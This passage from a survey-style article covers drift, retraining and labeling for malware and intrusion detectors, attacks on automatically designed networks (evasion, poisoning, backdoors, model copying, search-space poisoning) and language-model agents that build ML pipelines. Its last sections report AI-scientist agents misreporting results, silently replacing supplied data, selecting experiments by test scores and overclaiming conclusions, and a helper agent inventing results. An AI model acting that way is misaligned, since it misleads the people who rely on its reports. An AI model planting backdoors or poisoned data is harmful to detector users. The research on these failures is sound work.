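The decline was also uneven. DREBIN's quarterly scores in 2015 were 0.75, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.62. They fell to 0.31 in early 2017, rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and dropped to 0.14 in the fourth. A company that had based its retraining schedule on the first nine months would have been unprepared for the decline over the following nine months.

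Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the four years, DREBIN missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. The test data contained about 200,000 apps, roughly 20,000 of them malicious, so the detector missed about two-thirds of the malware while classifying about 92% of all apps correctly. Missed malware raises no alarm, and an operator who watched only the false alarms or the overall accuracy could easily have thought the detector was working.

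Android may be an extreme case, and these apps are now eight or more years old. Kan and colleagues found less decay on Windows programs. They trained decision trees on the first three months of the EMBER data from 2017 and 2018 and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. The score dropped in January 2018, but EMBER's creators had chosen harder files for that year, so the drop doesn't reflect natural change alone. The team also counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which probably left out much of the hard-to-recognize malware. On PDF files the AUT was 0.97, but that test lasted only ten weeks.

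EMBER2024 provides newer data, but its standard test covers only the 12 weeks after the training year. DREBIN's performance had barely declined after 12 weeks, so a good result on such a test is weak evidence of how well a model will work in its second year. EMBER2024 also has a separate challenge set for studying evasive malware. After examining this set and newly emerging families, Joyce and colleagues called for more research on robust classifiers.

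### What a better search can fix

An automated search can follow the three rules too. Kan and colleagues built one that chooses the percentage of malware in the training data. For each percentage, it trains a model on the older part of the training year and measures the AUT on the last four months. It then keeps the percentage that gives the highest AUT while the model's error rate stays under a limit.

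For DREBIN, the search set the share of malware in the training data to 55% instead of the natural 10%. Over the four test years, missed malware fell from 13,251 apps to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. The AUT for F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. The neural network's AUT rose more, from 0.49 to 0.53, with 20% malware in training.

The gains were larger over the first two years, when the test apps still resembled the validation apps. When the search maximized DREBIN's precision instead of F1, tuning raised precision over two years but lowered it over four. A validation set from late 2014 helps little in choosing settings for 2018.

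Retraining on new labeled examples helped much more than better settings did. When Kan and colleagues retrained the models every month on all the apps seen so far, the four-year AUT rose to 0.79 for DREBIN and 0.82 for the neural network.

### A pipeline that updates itself

Frequent retraining is awkward with ordinary AutoML tools. Purwanto and colleagues noted that the tools they tested could not update a model incrementally, so each update required a new training run. Yang and colleagues built a system that updates its model after every record, for use in networks without human operators. They tested it on samples of two intrusion datasets, with 28,307 records from CICIDS2017 and 12,159 from a 5G test network.

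The software first prepares the data by converting text to numbers, filling in missing values, rescaling the features, adding artificial examples of rare classes and dropping unhelpful features. It then compares four models that learn from one record at a time and keeps the best two. On both datasets these were adaptive random forests and streaming random patches, which are both ensembles of decision trees. Next it tunes the number of trees, from three to ten, and chooses between two drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM.

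The search chose DDM every time. This detector tracks how often a model is wrong. If the model has made errors on a share *p* of *n* records, the uncertainty of that share is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DDM stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. In its usual form, it issues a warning when the current sum exceeds the stored *p* by twice the stored *s*, and it signals drift when the sum exceeds the stored *p* by three times the stored *s*.

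Each tree in an adaptive random forest has its own drift detector. When the detector issues a warning, the software starts training a spare tree on the incoming records. If the detector then signals drift, the spare replaces the old tree without anyone having to approve the change. The other trees stay in use throughout.

On CICIDS2017, the best version of the system, which used streaming random patches, was 99.25% accurate, compared with 93.17% for a single tree that learned from each record but had no drift detector. The difference can't be attributed to drift detection alone, because the better system also combined four trees.

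Yang and colleagues did not run a frozen model on the same stream, so we can't tell from their experiment how much updating helped. They report only cross-validation scores for their static models. The best of these, 99.82%, is higher than the updating system's score, but the comparison is unfair to the updating system because cross-validation lets a model train on data from every part of the recording. The recording, CICIDS2017, also covers only five days, which is short for a study of long-term change, and Engelen and colleagues found that a quarter of its records are meaningless fragments.

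One of the published scores also seems to be wrong. For the best system on CICIDS2017, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.25%, a precision of 99.133%, a recall of 99.075% and an F1 score of 99.093%. Their other results imply that about a fifth of the records are attacks, so the accuracy should be about 99.65%. All four numbers would agree if the recall were 97.075% and the F1 score 98.093%, a change of one digit in each. The system would then miss 2.9% of attacks instead of 0.9%.

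### How late the labels arrive

The system classifies each record and then immediately learns from its correct label. This is a standard way to test such models, and it works because the dataset already contains the labels. Connections on a real network don't come with labels, which both the classifier and DDM need.

Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 partly because Miller and others had found that antivirus verdicts become stable only after about a year. The monthly retraining in both TESSERACT studies used verdicts that had had much longer to settle than those a company would have had at the time. A company retraining in March 2015, for example, would have had only the first verdicts on February's apps. An AUT of about 0.8 is therefore probably too optimistic for automatic retraining.

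Waiting for better labels also means training on older data. If a company waited a year, its newest training data would always be a year old, and DREBIN's AUT in its second year was only 0.51. Waiting three months would have hurt performance much less, at least at first, because the score was almost the same in the second quarter as in the first. The best delay depends on how fast the malware is changing, which the company can't measure well without labels.

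### Training on the model's own answers

Software can avoid the wait for labels by retraining the model on its own predictions. This works well if the model is usually right about new files, but retraining on a wrong prediction can make the mistake permanent.

Suppose a new malware family appears and the detector flags 30% of its files. The software labels those files malicious and the other 70% harmless, then retrains. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the new model judges each file in the family by a majority vote of three similar files from the previous month. If *p* is the share flagged in one month, the share in the next month is

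$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The detection rate falls from 30% to 22%, then to 12%, 4% and 0.5%. After four rounds, the detector has learned to miss almost all samples of the family, even though the malware itself has not changed.

The same rule also works in the other direction. If the first model flags 70% of the family, the later ones flag 78%, 88%, 96% and 99.5%. Self-labeling therefore strengthens whatever the model already believes about most of a family, and its developers can't tell from its predictions whether that belief is right. Real models are more complicated than a three-file vote, and older training data would slow the process down. But the danger is greatest for new kinds of attack, where the first model is least reliable. (Attackers can also exploit automatic retraining deliberately, by feeding it misleading files.)

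Labels from other antivirus products break this circle only if those products make different mistakes.

### Sending selected files to analysts

A company can instead pay people to label some of the files. In the usual method, active learning, software chooses the files that are likely to improve the model most. Kan and colleagues used its simplest form, which selects the files the model is least certain about. They retrained the models each month with the new labels.

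The table gives the results over four years. The third column is based on 80 files a day, the number that Miller and colleagues estimate an average company can label by hand.

| Share of new apps labeled | Labels over four years | Working days per month | DREBIN's AUT | Neural network's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
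| 10% | 20,127 | 5.2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 13.1 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 52.5 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labeling 1% of the apps, which takes half a day a month, gave almost half the benefit of labeling all of them, which would take more working days than there are in a month. Labeling that 1% also helped the detectors far more than tuning the malware percentage did. This is the best evidence in these studies for keeping some human work in the process.

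The benefit was sometimes slow to appear. Over the first two years, labeling 1% of the apps raised the neural network's AUT only from 0.64 to 0.66. Tuning the malware percentage gave an AUT of 0.67 without any new labels.

Labeling could also take much more work in practice. Kan and colleagues sampled their apps from a collection that now holds more than 22 million, so 1% of a large company's files could be far more than 42 a month. Their experiment doesn't show whether 42 labels would still be enough with a hundred times as many apps. The labels also came from antivirus verdicts rather than analysts, who might disagree about difficult files.

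A detector can also quarantine uncertain files instead of classifying them, but a person then has to examine them. Over four years, DREBIN quarantined 29,391 apps, almost 15 times as many as the 1% method sent for labeling, but its AUT rose only to 0.54. The neural network quarantined 35,127 and reached 0.61. In the 2018 study, quarantine even lowered MaMaDroid's AUT, from 0.32 to 0.28. The model also learns nothing from quarantined files unless someone adds the analysts' answers to the training data.

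### A new family that nobody labels

Selecting the files a detector is uncertain about misses the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. If a new malware family closely resembles harmless software, the detector may give all of the family's files low scores, and the selection method will then never send them to an analyst.

Suppose a company checks 100,000 files a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless files. In the second month, a new family accounts for 200 of the 1,000 malicious files. The detector and the company's antivirus sources miss all 200, and the monitoring software counts them as harmless.

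| | First month | Second month, as measured | Second month, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware missed | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| New malware missed | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 99.85% | 99.86% | 99.66% |
| Malware caught | 95% | 95% | 76% |

Measured accuracy goes up slightly, because the second month contains less of the known malware that the detector sometimes misses. DDM therefore records fewer errors than before and does not declare drift. With correct labels, the error rate in the second month would more than double, from 0.15% to 0.34%, and DDM would trigger a replacement. If the software retrains on the labels it has, it will learn from 200 malicious files marked as harmless.

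The company could find the new family by having analysts check a random sample of the files that the detector passed. In this example, about one passed file in 500 belongs to the family. A sample of 1,000 would include at least one such file about 87% of the time, but checking it would take more than 12 working days at 80 files a day. A sample of 80 would take one day but include such a file only about 15% of the time. Analysts would still have to recognize the file as malicious, which might be hard if every antivirus product had passed it.

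## Attack experiments on automatically designed models

The malware family in the last example escaped detection because it happened to resemble harmless software. Attackers can also create this resemblance deliberately through evasion, which means making small changes to a file until the detector classifies it as harmless. In poisoning, they corrupt the data from which the model learns. Architecture searches normally don't account for either attack, but people who design networks by hand have mostly aimed for accuracy too, so experiments are needed to tell whose networks are easier to attack.

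### Ten search methods against seven hand-designed networks

In 2021, Pang and colleagues compared networks from ten neural architecture search methods, including DARTS, with seven well-known hand-designed networks, such as ResNet and DenseNet. They trained all 17 with the same settings to classify small photographs from the datasets CIFAR10 (ten classes), CIFAR100 (100 classes) and ImageNet32 (60 classes). On CIFAR10, the automatically designed networks were 96.7% to 97.2% accurate and the hand-designed ones 95.1% to 96.8%.

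For the evasion test, the researchers slightly altered 1,000 test images, trying to make the network assign each one to a particular wrong class. The easiest target was the class to which the network gave the second-highest probability, and the hardest was the class with the lowest. On CIFAR10, the attack succeeded against the automatically designed networks more than 90% of the time with the easiest target and more than 75% with the hardest. It succeeded less often against the hand-designed networks, although the paper shows those rates only in graphs. The automatically designed networks were also generally more vulnerable when the attacker could only submit images and see the network's output. When the researchers allowed larger changes, the gap narrowed because the attack succeeded against nearly every network.

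The automated networks also tended to fail on the same images. With the hardest target, more than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven of the ten automated networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since fooling seven networks out of ten is easier than fooling seven out of seven.

Pang and colleagues tried four other attacks:

- **Poisoning.** They gave some of the training images random labels. With 20% of the CIFAR100 labels corrupted, the automated networks lost 4 points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.
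- **Backdoors.** An attacker modifies a network so that any image with a certain small pattern gets the label the attacker wants. On CIFAR10, this worked almost every time on most of the automated networks, and their accuracy on normal images fell by less than 3 points.
- **Copying.** An attacker sends queries to a network and trains a copy on the answers. After 8,000 queries, copies of two automated networks were generally closer to the originals than copies of ResNet and DenseNet were. The difference nearly vanished when the copy was itself a ResNet.
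- **Disclosure of training data.** An attacker tries to tell whether a given image was in the training set. On CIFAR100, the average AUC was more than 0.05 higher for the automated networks. The hand-designed ones were close to random guessing.

The results are modest for disclosure but larger for evasion and backdoors. Pang and colleagues also mention a study from the same period that found automatically designed networks easier to evade.

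### Why fast learners are easier to attack

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that most search methods save time by judging candidates before training has finished. DARTS, for instance, trains the network weights for only one step before it adjusts the architecture again. Candidates that improve quickly at the start therefore have an advantage over those that would be just as good after full training.

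How quickly a network learns depends on how its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, behaves. Training moves the weights the opposite way. If the loss surface is smooth, the gradient stays roughly the same between nearby points, so training can take large steps. If different examples give similar gradients, a small batch is enough to find the direction. Before training, the gradients of the hand-designed networks varied more than 100 times as much as those of the automatically designed ones.

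An evasion attack uses the gradient of the loss, as training does, but it changes the image instead of the weights and tries to raise the loss. Pang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a loss that is smooth in the weights is also smooth in the input. A network that is easy to train therefore also gives an attacker reliable directions for changing the image. Attackers who can't see the gradient have to estimate it from queries, and need fewer queries if it is smooth and steady. In a poisoning attack, a network that fits its training data easily will also fit the corrupted labels easily.

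The networks' structure reflected the preference for models that learn quickly. Their building blocks were wide and shallow, and most had several skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged and help gradients flow through the network.

Much of this evidence is correlational, and the published plots of the loss surface cover only two networks of each kind. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers rebuilt the DARTS network with a deeper block, with its skip connections replaced, or with both changes, and attacked it again on CIFAR10.

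| Version of the DARTS network | Evasion, easiest target | Evasion, hardest target | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points |
| Deeper block | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points |
| Skip connections replaced | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points |

Both changes helped, as the explanation predicts, but the attacker still succeeded about two times in three against the hardest target. The changes also made poisoning more damaging, probably because a deeper network is harder to fit to the clean part of the data. For the search itself to find deeper blocks, it would have to train each candidate more, which would take more time.

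The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images with their correct labels. It made DARTS about as robust as the hand-designed networks. Other automatically designed networks, such as DrNAS, remained less accurate and easier to attack, so users can't assume this defense will work equally well on every network a search returns.

elShehaby (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, found that adding layers to neural networks for intrusion detection could make them significantly less robust without necessarily improving their performance. The effect on image networks was smaller. The number of layers isn't the same as the depth of a repeated block, but the result is a reason to test Pang and colleagues' remedy on traffic data before relying on it.

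### Corrupting the search itself

Pang and colleagues corrupted the data used to train finished architectures. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead corrupted the data that DARTS used to search for architectures. They then trained the resulting networks on clean CIFAR10 data, so any loss of accuracy had to come from a poor architecture.

DARTS withstood the researchers' main attack, which subtly changed up to 10% of the images but left the labels correct. The final networks were 97.0% to 97.3% accurate, compared with 97.2% without an attack. They think one reason is that the clean images, which lead the search toward useful operations, greatly outnumber the altered ones.

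Random wrong labels did more damage. Accuracy fell to 96.2% with 5% of the labels corrupted and to 96.4% with 10%. Five architectures drawn at random from the same search space averaged 96.9%, so the victim would have done better, on average, by picking one at random than by running the search.

The loss was still only about one point. To see how large it could get, Coalson and colleagues made DARTS search for the worst architecture, and the resulting networks were still 93.5% accurate. The experts who chose the operations in the DARTS search space had made a really bad network hard to produce. This doesn't contradict Pang and colleagues' finding on poisoning, which concerned the final training rather than the architecture search. A company that used the same corrupted data for both stages could suffer both losses.

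Malware data can contain wrong labels even without an attack. But the malicious files in EMBER2024 that every antivirus product initially missed make up only 0.2% of the dataset, far below the 5% at which DARTS began to perform worse. An attacker would need many mislabeled files to spoil a search, and would probably do more harm by using them to get one malware family accepted.

The search space can be more vulnerable than the data. Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021), in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, added useless operations to the list from which the search method ENAS builds networks. Adding 300 copies of an operation that discards most of its input raised the error rate on test images from 25% to 82%. Anyone who looked at the list would notice 300 copies, but adding just four useless operations still raised the error rate to 32%. The 25% baseline is suspiciously high,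 since the ENAS network in Pang and colleagues' study had an error rate of 3.2%. Wu and colleagues may have measured networks that were not fully trained, in which case the damage to a finished product could be smaller. The attacker would also have to tamper with the AutoML software itself.

### Searching for accuracy and robustness together

The natural remedy is to make robustness part of the search's objective. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) did this with an evolutionary search on CIFAR10. It scored each candidate on its accuracy on normal images and the share of its correct answers that stayed correct under attack. It used a weak, single-step attack because a stronger one would have reduced that share to zero for almost every candidate, leaving the search no way to compare their robustness.

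Early trials exposed a flaw in this kind of objective. A network that labels every CIFAR10 image "airplane" is right 10% of the time, and no change to an image will alter its answer, so it keeps 100% of its correct answers under attack. Suppose that the search ranks networks by the harmonic mean of the two scores. The useless network gets

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.182$$

while a network that labels 80% of the images correctly and keeps a tenth of those answers under attack gets only 0.178. Valentim and colleagues gave more weight to normal accuracy and penalized any network that put more than 90% of the images in one class. The same trap exists in security, since nobody can evade a detector that flags every file.

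The table compares the best network from five searches with NSGA-Net, the automatically designed network from which the searches started. Each network's scores under attack count only images it classified correctly beforehand. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training and test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, unaltered images | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Normal training, one-step attack | 39.7% | 47.9% |
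| Normal training, 20-step attack | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 47.1% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial training, reduced AutoAttack with a limit on total change | 60.8% | 71.0% |

The search improved resistance to the weak attack used in its objective, but a stronger attack of the same kind defeated both the new network and the older one almost completely. After adversarial training, the new network did worse than the older one on the main test, which limited the change to each pixel, but better when the limit applied to the total change. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training settings suited the older network better because the new one has eight times as many parameters.

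Adversarial training changed the results far more than the choice of architecture did. Without it, both networks failed against a determined attacker. This makes the gap that Pang and colleagues found less important, since a hand-designed network without any defense isn't safe either.

Other searches have the same difficulty with strong attacks. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, lists a method called REASON whose network is 78.9% accurate on ImageNet, 43.1% under a one-step attack and 18.3% under a 100-step attack. *ProARD* (2025) reduces the computation needed to use a stronger attack in the search. It runs a 20-step attack on 2,000 networks and trains a small model to predict the accuracy and robustness of others, so the search itself needs no further attacks. Someone still has to choose the attack, and the robustness predictions apply only to that attack.

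### Attacks on traffic detectors

Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test for security by attacking the LightGBM intrusion detector that their AutoML system had tuned. They used three methods on samples of CICIDS2017 and the 5G dataset. FGSM is the one-step attack that NERO-Net used in its search, and BIM repeats it in smaller steps. The third method targets decision trees.

| Evasion method | CICIDS2017: accuracy | CICIDS2017: malicious records caught | 5G data: accuracy | 5G data: malicious records caught |
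|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Decision-tree attack | 78.6% | 1.8% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| FGSM | 86.3% | 32.4% | 40.6% | 3.0% |
| BIM | 88.3% | 42.8% | 38.7% | 0.07% |

On the 5G data, the detector caught only about one in 1,500 malicious records under the BIM attack. On CICIDS2017, the decision-tree attack left it less accurate than a detector that never raised an alarm, which would be about 80% accurate on those records, so the damage was more serious than it looks from the accuracy figures. The most damaging method on one dataset was the least damaging on the other, so testing against a single attack could be very misleading.

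FGSM and BIM need a gradient, which decision trees don't have, so the altered records were probably made for a different model and then misclassified by LightGBM as well. A tree-based detector isn't safe just because an attacker can't calculate its gradient.

As a defense, Yang and colleagues trained a second LightGBM model to recognize the altered records, and it achieved an F1 score above 99.4% for every attack and dataset. They removed the records it detected from the training data, retrained the intrusion detector and reported F1 scores of 99.4% to 99.9% on the test set. If the test set contained only unaltered traffic, this recovery is unsurprising, because the experiment then nearly repeated the original one. The second model's scores are better evidence for the defense, but the team trained each version of the model on the same type of attack it had to catch, and a real attacker could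 use a different type.

The experiment also can't show whether automation made the detector more vulnerable to attack, because there was no hand-built model for comparison. The team attacked only the tuned model, although it had a LightGBM model with default settings from an earlier experiment that had an F1 score of 99.5% on CICIDS2017.

*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) tested models that update after every record, using traffic from internet-connected household devices. Before any attack, an ensemble called leveraging bagging was 99.6% accurate and streaming random patches 99.4%. Under attack, their accuracy fell to 83.4% and 91.4%. A search that ranked the two by accuracy without an attack would choose leveraging bagging for its 0.2-point lead, even though it was 8 points less accurate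 than streaming random patches under attack.

After adversarial training, both models kept 98.5% accuracy under attack. Three other models, trained in the same way, fell to between 93.3% and 96.3%. One of these, the adaptive random forest, had the highest ordinary accuracy of the five, so choosing a model by ordinary accuracy would again have meant choosing one that was less accurate under attack.

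These figures are probably too optimistic because the attack changed one feature at a time and never combined changes that had failed separately, and the researchers tested the models on records the models had already learned from. Adversarial training also made the two best models less accurate and less stable while they learned from the stream. One drift detector, EDDM, raised fewer alarms for the adversarially trained versions, but Nwokoye and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of better adaptation.

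### From altered numbers to working malware

How far the image results carry over depends on the type of model. Pang and colleagues' explanation applies most directly to networks like the one Brown and colleagues designed with DARTS for cloud servers, whose input is process measurements arranged as a small image. It doesn't apply to the tree ensembles that most AutoML tools choose for security data, because it depends on how smooth and steady a model's gradient is, and trees have no gradient. Tools that stop unpromising candidates early might still favor tree models that learn quickly, but it is unclear why this would help an attacker.

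Attackers also have less freedom with security data than with images. They can adjust any pixel in a photograph, but malware has to keep working after every change. In a table of network traffic, the average packet size has to equal the number of bytes divided by the number of packets. An attack that changes these three numbers independently can produce a record that no real connection could have. Nwokoye and colleagues didn't check for this, so some of their successful evasions may be impossible in practice. *TabularBench* (2024) enforces such constraints and compares more than 200 neural networks on five realistic tabular tasks, but it leaves out tree ensembles.

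*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that researchers should attack malware detectors with modified programs rather than modified feature values. The paper used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find changes that fool a detector, and then trained the detector on the results. It tested this method on the machine-learning component of a commercial antivirus product that analyzes the behavior of running programs. The component was vulnerable at first but became almost perfectly robust, with no loss of performance on unmodified programs.

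Automation can therefore strengthen a detector as well as weaken it. But the guarantee in that study covers only well-defined attackers, so a person who knows malware has to specify which changes an attacker could make.

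## Experiments with language-model agents that write the whole pipeline

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. Unlike most of the searches described so far, it doesn't depend on a list of options written by people. Given a folder of Windows programs, an agent could extract new features itself, for instance by writing a parser for digital signatures. It could also write the code that measures the detector's performance and change that code later, so it may control both the search and the score that guides it.

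### One agent's loop

One popular way to run such an agent is the "autoresearch" loop. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) traces the name to an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which agents improved the training script of a small language model over hundreds of unattended trials. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used the loop to look for prediction models that are easy to interpret. It worked as follows:

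1. The researchers gave the agent two measures of quality, a file containing a simple starter model, and a table with the scores of existing models.
2. The agent thought of a new idea and rewrote the file. It was allowed to change only this file.
3. It tested the new model and added the model's name, basic idea and scores to the table.
4. It used the table as its memory and returned to step 2. Its instructions told it never to pause and ask whether to continue, so it ran until somebody stopped it.

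The agent could try any model it could write as a program, but the researchers still decided how to score it. They also told the agent not to write the test answers into the file without building a model.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, an agent using this loop built software for aligning Quran recitations with the text. The software did about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline that people had worked on for months, and it replaced that pipeline in the finished application.

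### Language models in intrusion detection

There is less evidence from security. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDP-LLM* that few studies have examined whether language models can build even the data preparation for an intrusion detector. Their system writes code, but only within narrow limits. Ordinary software summarizes the training data, and a language model picks one of nine ways to handle rare attack types. Two further agents write Python functions that transform the data and select features. If a function fails automatic checks, the language model gets an error report and up to two more attempts.

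People set nearly everything else, including the numerical thresholds for dropping features. With one representative classifier for each dataset, the system had a higher weighted F1 score on UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD than every conventional feature-selection method the team tried. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, so the rarest attacks barely affect it. The team also didn't compare the system with a pipeline built by a security specialist on the same data.

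The system's rules let it remove a column as a leak only if someone has already verified the leak. Feature selection favors columns that predict the label, so unless a person intervened, the system would probably keep the protocol and "time to live" columns in UNSW-NB15, which nearly determine the label.

Yang (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted AutoML Framework for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, gave the language model a narrower role, in which it wrote no code. Llama 3.1, a small model that ran on the same computer as the experiment, received only the number of records, the number and types of features, and the size of each class. It returned settings for balancing the classes, selecting features and searching for hyperparameters. Other software checked the settings against limits that Yang had written, then ran an ordinary Bayesian search.

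Yang tested the system on samples from CICIDS2017 and IoTID20, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected household devices. The table converts the published accuracies into numbers of errors.

| Method | CICIDS2017: errors in 5,360 test records | IoTID20: errors in 12,516 test records | Search time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random forest | 23 | 116 | 2 and 2 |
| Ordinary AutoML, 10 trials | 25 | 146 | 37 and 30 |
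| Ordinary AutoML, 30 trials | 20 | 104 | 128 and 72 |
| With the language model, 10 trials | 17 | 102 | 47 and 36 |

With ten trials each, the version with the language model made fewer errors. Compared with the 30-trial search, it made three fewer errors on one dataset and two fewer on the other, and took less than half the time on the first and half the time on the second. The language model's reply added only five to seven seconds. Yang used one random split and one random seed, so such small differences could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

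Even the gain at ten trials may not come from the language model. The new version spent all its trials on LightGBM, within a narrow range of settings that Yang had defined in advance, while ordinary AutoML divided its trials among three model types. Changing only this part of the system produced half of the total F1 gain on CICIDS2017 and about nine-tenths on IoTID20. A fair test would give ordinary AutoML the same range without the language model, but the study doesn't include one.

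The IoTID20 model also relied heavily on the source port and the destination address. An address may reveal which machine the laboratory attackers chose, and it would be meaningless on another network. Engelen and colleagues advised removing addresses from CICIDS2017. Llama couldn't have detected the problem in IoTID20, because the summary it received contained no column names.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Objective AutoML Framework for Efficient Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) extends this approach to a search that also optimizes the model's speed and size. The language model again narrows the search before it starts.

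Microsoft has tested agents on a related task that involves no classifier training: writing detection rules, or code that looks for specific signs of an attack. In *AVDA*, Bulut and Batta (2026) gave language models access to a company's existing rules, data formats and style guides. On 22 of the detections, they compared automatic quality scores with practitioners' judgments and found a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An agent that kept the rule with the higher automatic score would therefore sometimes keep the one practitioners considered worse.

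### Competitions and open research questions

General tests of agents provide more evidence about whether they can do the engineering. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. According to *AutoMLGen* (2025), engineers chose them by screening 586 competitions by hand, then made new splits of the data into training and test sets. The agent has 24 hours to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have earned one against the human entrants.

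In October 2024, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly useful as a historical baseline. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can also perform very differently depending on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

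A Kaggle competition provides a clear question, labeled data and a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without most of these. They had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 write papers answering the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of language-model use, graphics processors and web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

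For one of the questions, the agent had to design a detector of distribution shift for models pretrained on many tables of data. Such a detector does much the same job as a drift monitor for a malware classifier.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

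The agent working on distribution shift tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper claiming that the detector it was looking for could not exist. Most of its evidence came from shifts it had created artificially. The reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap". A company that trusted this paper might have abandoned a useful kind of monitoring because of a few quick tests.

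More feedback did not help the agents. They could ask a second copy of the language model to review their drafts, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on distribution shift with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding. This agent improved on the earlier result by finding a dataset with a real shift, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

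Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The team acknowledges that some of its members were publicly skeptical of rapid automation before the experiment, and it released most of its material so that others could check its judgment. The result suggests that the agents' weak point is deciding which experiment would settle a question. Engelen and colleagues had to make that kind of decision when they investigated why a model did well on CICIDS2017. The result doesn't show that agents would fail at routine work on a malware detector, where the goal is clearer.

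The team read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught each error.

### How agents misjudge their own results

Earlier agents had more trouble with evaluation. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write up the results. The researchers invented a task whose answers the language models couldn't have learned in training. The systems had to build a classifier that recognized whether a sequence of colored shapes obeyed a hidden rule.

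To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test data, and sometimes in the training data. Even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%. They found no case of either system accessing the test labels during training. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above these levels in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. In these runs, it had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated. The finished papers sometimes did not mention this.

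The systems also chose performance measures carelessly. The researchers supplied two equally valid measures and varied their order in the instructions. With one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, but with the other it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used another measure, such as the F1 score or the training loss. The researchers found no evidence that either system picked a measure because it made the results look better.

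They did find a bias in which experiments the systems selected. For each project, they collected five versions that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the version with the best validation score had the worst test score. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and make the same choices as before.

| Version selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
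|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst version almost half the time when that version had the best test score. The score published for that version would then be too high, for the same reason that the winner of a hyperparameter search looks too good on its validation data. Newer language models may make fewer careless choices than those in this 2025 study. But both systems passed test scores to the step that selected experiments, and a better language model does not fix that design flaw.

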